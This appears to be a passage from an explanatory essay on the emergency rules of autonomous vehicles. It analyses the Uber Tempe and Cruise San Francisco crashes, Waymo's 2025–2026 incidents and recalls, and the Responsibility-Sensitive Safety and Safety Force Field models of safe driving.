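|---|---|
| None for the pedestrian (the actual crash) | 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | 24 mph (38 km/h) |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph (29 km/h) |

If Uber had dropped action suppression and allowed braking to soften an impact, but had kept the 5 m/s³ limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. If Uber had raised only that limit, the software would still have suppressed the braking. Uber would have had to change all three rules to make a large difference this late.

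The 7 m/s² limit was also well below what the car could do. Local police calculated that the Volvo could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², on that stretch of road. At that rate it would stop from 43 mph in just under 21 metres. So the collision that the software treated as unpreventable was at the limit of what the brakes and tyres could have prevented. In practice the car would probably still have hit her, since even a tenth of a second's delay in the brakes would have used up the margin.

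On the other hand, if the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the start, it would have reached Herzberg's path about 0.4 seconds later, and she would have walked at least another half metre. The damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, so she had already passed the middle of the bumper when it hit her. These figures are not enough to tell whether she would have got clear.

The engineer Todd Humphreys made a similar estimate from the preliminary findings, which put the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. He told the UT Radionavigation Lab's readers that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph. This matches 1.3 seconds of braking at 6.5 m/s², the preliminary report's threshold for emergency braking. The estimate overstates the slowing by allowing no time for braking to build up, but understates it by ignoring the extra time that a slowing car takes to cover the distance.

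Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In the simulations, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. The system was specified to avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided some independent support when it recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

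Uber ran its own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018. The newer software classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake in time to prevent the crash. It had better perception and prediction as well as new braking rules, so the simulation cannot show how much each contributed. But the braking rules could hardly have mattered at that distance, because the car had more than twice the room it needed for an ordinary stop. Most of the harm came from the 4.4 seconds that the original software took to recognise the danger, and its braking rules then delayed braking for most of the time that remained.

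### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, and in the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and did not look up until about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information from the self-driving system, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

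An attentive operator could probably have prevented the collision. Investigators found that Herzberg was clearly visible under the street lights, and estimated that an operator who was watching would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start braking. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anybody to respond.

Investigators also put much of the responsibility on Uber. People are very bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Researchers call this automation complacency. The operator had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency, and listed poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators as contributing causes.

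Uber had a camera pointing at the operator in each car, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. The division had a technical team for system safety, but the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* notes that it had no separate operational safety department, safety manager or formal safety plan.

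The NTSB also cited two contributing factors outside the company. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment, and Arizona's oversight of autonomous vehicle testing was insufficient. Among other things, the agency recommended that federal regulators require and evaluate safety self-assessments from companies that test these vehicles.

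NTSB investigations do not assign legal blame. In March 2019 a prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, after the company had settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

### What was unintended

Uber's engineers had written a rule for unavoidable collisions, under which the car would slow gradually and the operator would deal with the emergency. The software followed that rule, so the slowdown itself was intended.

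Uber did not intend the effect the rule had when the operator was looking away. The software had identified an obstacle directly ahead and could have braked at up to 7 m/s², but it did not. Action suppression existed to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. After one second, the software had confirmed that this hazard was real, so false alarms were no longer a reason to hold back. The only other justification in the NTSB's account is that the operator would step in.

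The crash resulted partly from a rule made for another purpose and partly from an unexamined interaction between decisions. Uber turned off Volvo's braking because of radar interference, removed the second operator to run more cars, and delayed its own system's braking to avoid false alarms. Each decision made the car depend more on one person's attention. The NTSB described this as a loss of safety redundancy, meaning that fewer independent safeguards remained if one failed.

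Uber had already caught 18 operators with their phones, so it seems the company should have expected this outcome. That is an argument about negligence more than about intent, because a company can have good reason to foresee a result without intending it.

Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that braking hard would have seriously endangered anyone else, so the car did not face a dilemma between one person's safety and another's. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph because of rules about false alarms and smooth driving, when almost any braking would have been better for her.

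### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. It limited the cars to 25 mph and put two people in each. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

The company also changed each of the software rules that had mattered in Tempe. The software now keeps an object's tracking history when the object's classification changes, and it can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened action suppression in stages, testing the effects as it went, and then removed it. The car now brakes hard even when it can only reduce the severity of a crash, and its braking can build up four times as fast, at 20 m/s³. The NTSB mentions no change to the 7 m/s² limit.

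Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both try to brake. Engineers could therefore resolve, within months, the incompatibility that had justified turning off Volvo's system.

The cars might now brake for hazards that did not exist, but Uber reported no increase in hard braking due to false alarms. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from Uber itself and covers a single mile of road at no more than 25 mph. At 45 mph, the software has to judge hazards from much further away, where mistakes are more likely, and a needless emergency stop is more dangerous. The results therefore do not show whether Uber could have safely removed the delay under its testing conditions in Tempe.

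## San Francisco, 2023: the rule to pull over after a crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, and stopped with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. The taxi moved when it should have stayed still, the opposite of the error in Tempe, where Uber's software delayed braking for a second.

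The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and Cruise (2024) published the two reports together. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public copy of its report is heavily redacted. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford's law school, describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both reports and recommends reading the reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give. They still contain much that is unfavourable to Cruise.

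### What the car detected

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a Nissan beside it on the left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. The woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

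| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right |
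| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | Rises to 7.7 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The car had detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her, and it classified her correctly until the Nissan struck her. It more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. But Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that speeding up left less time to react to anything unexpected.

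The planner checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would get in the Cruise car's way, but not whether they would hit each other. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before it happened. When the Nissan hit her, in view of the Cruise car's cameras, the planner still predicted that neither would enter the car's lane.

The pedestrian was on the Nissan's hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently as she tumbled. It last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. The car braked because the software had detected an object ahead, whose type it had not determined.

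Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if its software had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. That would have left the software no time to recognise her there. But it could have reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.1 seconds before she landed. The car was then about 23 metres from where it later hit her. If it had taken half a second to respond and then braked at only 2 m/s², it would have stopped with more than 3 metres to spare. So it is hard to see why Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

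The car only needed a rule to slow down when someone in the next lane has just been hit. It could have followed that rule without predicting where the pedestrian would land. Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic", which may be fair.

### How a side impact led to a pullover

After any collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on the estimated severity, the kind of object involved and the part of the car that was hit, among other things. In the most serious cases, the car made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. In many others, it drove to the edge of the road and parked, which Cruise called an outermost lane stop.

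The software inferred the point of impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. By then, the pedestrian was so close that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The front bumper had hit her, and the left front wheel ran over her a quarter of a second later.

After a side impact, the car was meant to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, so it should not have needed to move. However, the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map, and the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop.

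Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that a driving system should reach after a fault or crash. Koopman notes that "minimal" is an overstatement. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the term, requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. How the car reaches that stop can also matter a great deal.

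The rule makes sense after a minor side impact. Suppose a passing van clips the car's mirror. If the car stays in its lane, another vehicle may run into it, and it may block an ambulance. Moving a few metres to the kerb removes both dangers, and nobody is in the car's path. Human drivers often do the same after a scrape. Cruise also had a reason to keep its cars moving, because San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis that blocked traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the rule, though neither report establishes that it did.

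Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet, or a full block, to find a place to pull over. This one stopped after 20 feet because of a rule about mechanical faults. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. The software treated the difference as a malfunction and stopped the car. The software had briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them, although they were visible to a side camera the whole time.

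### Which part was perception and which was the rule

According to Exponent, the root cause of the second movement was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. If it had placed the pedestrian in front of the car, the existing rules would have called for an emergency stop. The map error was a contributing cause, and a correct map would presumably have kept the car where it was despite this mistake. On this view, Cruise's rule was reasonable, but the car applied it because its information was wrong.

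But the rule was also at fault. When choosing a response, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, a category that covers pedestrians and cyclists. It therefore made no difference that the software had stopped recognising her as a pedestrian. The car had just hit what it treated as a possible person, and the rule still required it to drive on. Even if she had been beside the car, as the software wrongly concluded, she might have been lying next to its rear wheels.

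The rule also relied on an estimate that was likely to be poor when it mattered, because a person close to a car is partly hidden from its sensors and a person underneath is almost completely hidden. Koopman argues that software should locate every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who might be under the car, before moving the car after a crash. Cruise's software tracked a pedestrian until she was hit a few feet away, then lost track of her and did not treat her disappearance as a reason to keep the car still.

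Cruise intended its cars to pull over after some collisions, but not after this one. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the problem as a car pulling over when that is "not the desired post-collision response". The dragging resulted from a rule written for milder collisions and an unexamined interaction between that rule, the tracking and the map. Engineers could have prevented it by improving any of the three, but changing the rule would also have protected people from other tracking and map errors.

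### What a human driver would have done

Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the woman too. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, while only 2.9 seconds separated the two impacts. Adding these times slightly overstates the difficulty of stopping in time, because a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it is braking. By Exponent's stopping calculation, a driver who braked within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact could have stopped in time, but only drivers at the fast end of its range would have reacted that quickly.

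Exponent judged the car's second movement much less favourably. It wrote that an alert and attentive driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

One reply is that real drivers are not always alert and attentive. A driver might panic, or feel a bump without seeing what caused it and pull over to look. In this crash, the driver of the Nissan fled. So the dragging does not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous overall than human drivers.

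The reply is a weak defence of the rule, though. A driver who moves the car in a panic has a second or two to think, whereas Cruise's engineers had years and put the same rule in every car. Koopman also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent credits the car with better predictions than a person could make when the car speeds up towards a pedestrian, but cites the limits of a human driver when the car fails to brake.

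A human driver's slowness might have helped, because nobody could stop, judge the situation and set off again in 0.05 seconds. During a longer pause, the driver would probably have remembered that a woman had just landed on the road in front of the car.

### Waiting for a person to look

Koopman's main recommendation is that a car should wait briefly for remote staff before moving after a crash. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator. If the notes are accurate, a wait of about three seconds after the first stop would have given someone enough time to see that the car should not move.

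A remote operator can also be wrong. Cruise first rated the crash as minor, partly because its remote centre had described it that way. But an operator who had just watched a pedestrian land on the hood would have had a strong reason to keep the car still, and a short wait would have had very little downside.

Regulators also objected to the car's second movement. On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit to run its driverless service. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds: that the pullover showed the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that Cruise had not disclosed the pullover when it met officials the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had played, or tried to play, the full video at that meeting, but had not pointed out the dragging. It did not find that they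 meant to mislead anyone.

Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days after the suspension, and in November it recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. It estimated that a similar failure, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year could average one to ten such collisions annually. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so even careful road testing could easily have missed the problem.

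The recall report says that the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. It does not say whether Cruise improved the tracking, changed the rule or did both, so outsiders cannot tell how the car would respond to a different tracking error. There was also little opportunity to see how the new version performed. When NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, closed its investigation, its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of its driving systems remained on public roads.

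### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A rule that makes a car wait for human confirmation can also cause trouble. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

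Asking for confirmation at a single broken traffic light is a precaution that delays one car by a few seconds. The delay grows steeply when hundreds of cars need an answer from the same people, and a test with one car would never reveal this. Here the unexamined interaction was between cars, rather than between rules inside one car. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first to clear a jam. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately.

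Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park. It then began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, as Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026.

The power cut is a weak argument against waiting after a crash. Collisions are much rarer than dark signals in a blackout, and they seldom happen to many cars at once. A short wait after each one would not normally create a queue, although a company would need to decide what its cars should do when nobody answers.

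### Freeway closures in 2026

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* matches these causes to separate events. On six occasions in Phoenix, cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into work zones. In the San Francisco area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane because their software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. That priority is sound on an open freeway, but near a closure it can send a car towards road workers.

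Another Waymo recall, from May 2026, is an even clearer case of a faulty response. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on faster roads could slow down without stopping after detecting a flooded lane it might be unable to cross. The software had detected the water, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem.

Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and resumed them in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

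On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had come after Waymo's corrective measures. The DMV's public statement describes what the cars did but not why. At the November closure, the cars may have followed the same mistaken priority as in May, failed to recognise the closure, or gone wrong in some other way.

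Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company says that, overall, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data.

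Those figures are a good reason not to judge Waymo's cars by a few alarming videos. But they are averages over millions of miles of mostly uneventful driving, and Waymo began offering freeway rides only in 2025. A rule that fails at construction closures could endanger road workers for a long time before it visibly affected the average. So before the DMV lifts the ban, it requires Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

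## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formal rule set when no safe option is left

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that anyone can read in advance. Uber, Cruise and Waymo wrote their rules in private, and outsiders learned about most of them only after something had gone wrong. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They wanted carmakers and regulators to agree on a mathematical definition of careful driving, so that engineers could prove that a car meets it.

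"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that road testing alone cannot show that a car is safe enough. The paper sets a target of one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. It estimates that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate this, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

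### Five rules and a formula

RSS formalises five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if someone else fails to yield.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. The calculation assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes fairly gently. The distance is safe if the cars still do not touch:

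d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

- d is the minimum safe distance (zero if the result is negative).
- v is the speed of the car behind, and u the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time of the car behind.
- a is the fastest that the car behind might accelerate during the response time.
- b is the minimum braking of the car behind after that.
- B is the maximum braking of the car in front.

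The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it responds. The third is its stopping distance, and the last is the stopping distance of the car in front. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. With these values, a car at 20 m/s must stay 34 metres behind one at the same speed, and 59 metres from anything stationary.

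A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, so two cars may drive side by side in neighbouring lanes. In a dangerous situation, RSS requires a "proper response". A car that has come too close to the one ahead must brake at b or harder once its response time is over, until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the situation is still dangerous. In San Francisco, this rule would have kept Cruise's car stationary if its software had located the woman.

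Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine how defensively cars drive. If B were infinite, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. If B is too low, the car ahead may brake harder than the formula allows for, and the car behind may hit it.

### What the no-collision claim assumes

If every road user complies with RSS, no collisions occur. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia". Their proof starts from the fact that two cars cannot collide unless their situation has first become dangerous. When it does, the gap between them is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The cars continue the response until the gap is safe again or they have stopped, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation.

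The proof also has to work in heavy traffic. RSS compares the car with each other road user separately. Each comparison may limit how much the car can accelerate, and a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. This is why RSS never requires a car to speed up when someone approaches too fast from behind, since a requirement to do so could conflict with braking for the car in front.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports an independent, computer-checked proof that cars following RSS do not collide, although the proof covers only movement along the lane.

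The conditions are demanding, however. Everyone must respond within the response time and be able to brake at b, and nobody may brake harder than B. The car must also locate everyone correctly, and its brakes must work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, through redundant sensors. In Tempe, even a planner that followed RSS perfectly could not have responded until the software recognised that Elaine Herzberg was in the car's path.

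Hasuo considers a world without accidents unrealistic, because human drivers will not all comply. An individual car that follows RSS gets the weaker guarantee that it will never be responsible for a collision, where "responsible" means having failed to make the proper response. By the logic of the proof, the no-collision guarantee never covers a dilemma, because every dilemma begins with somebody breaking a rule or with a failed assumption, such as the assumption that the brakes work.

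### A pedestrian inside the safe distance

In the constructed example, the pedestrian appears 28 metres ahead of a car at 20 m/s, far inside its safe distance of 59 metres. Whether the car is at fault for a collision depends on who had priority. RSS gives pedestrians priority on a typical residential street, where a car must be able to stop for someone standing in the road. On a faster road with a pavement, the car has priority and may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. If someone steps out when the car is already too close, the car is not responsible for hitting them. The car in the example is travelling at 72 km/h, so it is presumably on a road of this second kind.

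After its 0.3-second delay, the car complies with RSS whether it brakes at the minimum of 4 m/s² or at its full 7 m/s². It hits the pedestrian at 15 m/s with minimum braking and at 9.6 m/s with full braking.

The definitions may require even less than the minimum. Read literally, they do not require a car to brake at all for a pedestrian it cannot avoid. The duty to brake at b applies when a car gets too close to something already in its path. When a road user without priority fails to stop, the definition for crossing routes lets the car with priority "drive normally". The fifth rule adds a duty to evade, but only if a manoeuvre would avoid the collision completely.

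| Braking after 0.3 seconds | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| None (literal reading) | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² (RSS minimum) | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| 7 m/s² (the example car's limit) | 9.6 m/s (35 km/h) |

In its white paper *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, Mobileye expects a car to brake moderately when another vehicle cuts in too closely. It does not require the car to brake as hard as possible when braking can only soften the impact.

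Part of the problem is that the minimum braking figure, b, is suited to setting a following distance but also sets the standard for an emergency. Hasuo defines b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, and Mobileye defines it as the least that a human driver would reasonably use. In ordinary traffic, a low figure is cautious because a car assumed to brake gently has to keep further back. Raising b from 4 to 7 m/s² would cut the safe distance to a stationary object from 59 metres to 36. In an unavoidable collision, a low figure is less cautious because it allows a compliant car to hit someone at a higher speed.

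The fifth rule adds a sharp threshold, much like the one in Uber's software. Suppose the example car has no room to swerve. If the pedestrian appears 36 metres away, braking at 7 m/s² stops the car with more than a metre to spare, so the rule requires it. At 34 metres, the same braking would not quite prevent the collision, so the rule no longer requires it. A car that then braked only at the RSS minimum would hit the pedestrian at 48 km/h, while braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 10 km/h.

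Similarly, an evasive swerve counts only if the car's sideways acceleration stays within a set limit. With a limit of 2 m/s² and an empty lane beside the example car, the fifth rule would require it to brake and steer together, which would narrowly avoid the pedestrian. With a limit of 1 m/s², no permitted manoeuvre would avoid the pedestrian, so the rule would not require one.

Regulators could not simply set this limit high, because it is also used to calculate the safe sideways distance between cars, which must allow for a neighbouring car suddenly moving closer. With a 0.3-second response time and sideways braking of 2 m/s², raising the limit from 2 to 5 m/s² would increase the minimum gap between two cars driving straight from about 0.4 metres to 1.6, which is roughly all the space between ordinary cars in neighbouring lanes. A value chosen so that cars can drive side by side would also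 determine which emergency swerves RSS requires.

Whether the car is responsible can also depend on whether a parked van had hidden the pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not run out. Under the much stricter test in Mobileye's white paper, the car avoids responsibility only if it did not speed up, braked until the impact, and was slower on average than the pedestrian from the moment the pedestrian came into view. The example car averages 18 m/s over the 28 metres, so it would be responsible under the white paper's test but not under the original paper's.

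### When every escape would hit someone else

In the version of the example with two people in the lane and a third beside it, swerving would cause another collision, so RSS does not permit it. The car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as its developers have decided, and hits the two people. It would do the same with five people in the lane, because no RSS rule depends on how many people would be hit.

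RSS sets priorities by who is responsible for the danger, not by how much harm would result. A car following it must not hit someone who is behaving properly in order to save someone who is not, however many people are on each side. There is a good case for this, because the person beside the lane did nothing to create the danger, and people who follow the rules can reasonably expect that a car will not turn towards them. The car also does not have to estimate anyone's injuries in a fraction of a second.

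The argument is weaker when the person in the road is not to blame in any ordinary sense. A four-year-old who runs after a ball breaks the same constraint as an adult who ignores a red light. The woman in San Francisco had crossed against the signal, but she was in the Cruise car's lane because another driver had hit her.

Sometimes nobody in a collision is responsible for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car that follows another at a safe distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, which the following car then hits. The following car was entitled to assume that the leading car was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The leading car broke the safe-distance rule, but it was not part of the collision.

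### Mobileye's defence and Gerdes's objection

Mobileye chose not to weigh one collision against another. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017), the company's chief executive, argues that judgements of severity are subjective and can miss something crucial, such as a baby in the back seat of the car that the software decides to hit. If society wanted cars to cause a lesser collision to avoid a worse one, Mobileye could add this to the model and hold whoever started the chain of events responsible for all of it. Shashua also denies that RSS exists to protect manufacturers from liability, since human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as blame.

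The point about the baby is reasonable when a car would have to choose between two occupied vehicles. It is less persuasive when the car could avoid a pedestrian by scraping a fence. It also doesn't justify gentle braking, because a car can brake as hard as possible in its own lane without comparing one person's injuries with another's. RSS already allows a car to brake at up to B and makes the driver behind responsible for leaving enough room, which addresses the usual worry that hard braking will cause a rear-end collision. Mobileye could require full braking in unavoidable collisions without affecting the no-collision proof.

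Shashua also reports that Mobileye has found no accident in which RSS and common sense disagree about who is to blame. The company checked 37 crash types from a federal study that covers 99.4% of the light-vehicle crashes in its data. This is Mobileye's assessment of its own model, and the white paper leaves out loss of control, vehicle failures and crashes into stationary objects. It also covers only who is responsible, not how a car should behave in the last second before an impact.

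Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, points out in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that RSS does not explicitly deal with unavoidable collisions. The car will still behave in some way, he says, whether someone designed that behaviour or it "simply emerges from the rules". He accepts that manufacturers are not programming trolley problems, but thinks it is fair to ask what their cars would do in one.

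Gerdes does not want cars to count victims either, and has worked with Ford on a different set of rules based on the duties that drivers owe each other. So the objection is mainly that RSS leaves the car's behaviour undefined, and the pedestrian calculation supports it. Someone who knows only that a car follows RSS can tell that it should not swerve into a bystander, but not whether it will hit the person in front of it at 35 km/h or at 54 km/h.

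Mobileye could reply that RSS was meant to set limits on a planner rather than to be a complete one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do say that developers can implement it in different ways. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but each car's developers still have to specify the rest of the planner, and outsiders cannot learn from RSS alone how the car would respond to a dilemma.

Another criticism from the same group seems too harsh. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), which Gerdes co-wrote, says that RSS does not specifically consider cases where obeying the traffic code conflicts with avoiding harm to people. But Shashua had already written that a car may cross a solid line to avoid a collision. Mobileye goes further on its website, saying that a car must veer into the next lane if something suddenly appears ahead and the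 move would not cause another crash.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar model from NVIDIA. Each road user has a safety procedure, which for a car means braking firmly to a stop while keeping a steady course. Each road user "claims" the space it could pass through during this procedure. When two claims are about to overlap, each road user must do at least as much to reduce the overlap as its safety procedure would. As with RSS, no collisions occur if everyone complies. The models differ when a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. NVIDIA's model always requires the car to brake, even when it has priority and a collision is inevitable. It permits a swerve that improves on the safety procedure but never requires one, even into an empty lane, partly because evasive manoeuvres can endanger other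 people in ways that are hard to predict. RSS requires a swerve if it would prevent the collision, but is less clear about whether the car must brake when nothing would prevent it.

A week after NVIDIA announced its Safety Force Field, Mobileye accused it of copying RSS. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) calls the model a close replica and lists all five RSS rules as copied. The two models are very similar, but the fifth rule is a poor example of copying because NVIDIA makes swerving optional. Mobileye's complaint that NVIDIA had not properly specified the safety procedure is stronger, because how fast a car hits a pedestrian depends on how hard that procedure makes it brake.

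### RSS in current cars and standards

Mobileye still presents the same five rules, and its *MaaS and Robotaxis at Scale* names RSS as one of its robotaxi system's two main safety frameworks. The other includes an independent software layer that checks every driving decision. Volkswagen's self-driving ID. Buzz uses a driving policy based on RSS, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. Uber announced that it would offer rides in the vehicle in Los Angeles from 2026. In China, an industry alliance approved a standard in 2019 that uses RSS to define the minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and the proper response.

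IEEE 2846, a broader standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out the minimum assumptions a driving system should make about how other road users might reasonably behave, according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022). These assumptions correspond to inputs of the RSS formula, such as how hard the car in front may brake. The standard does not prescribe RSS or any other single model.

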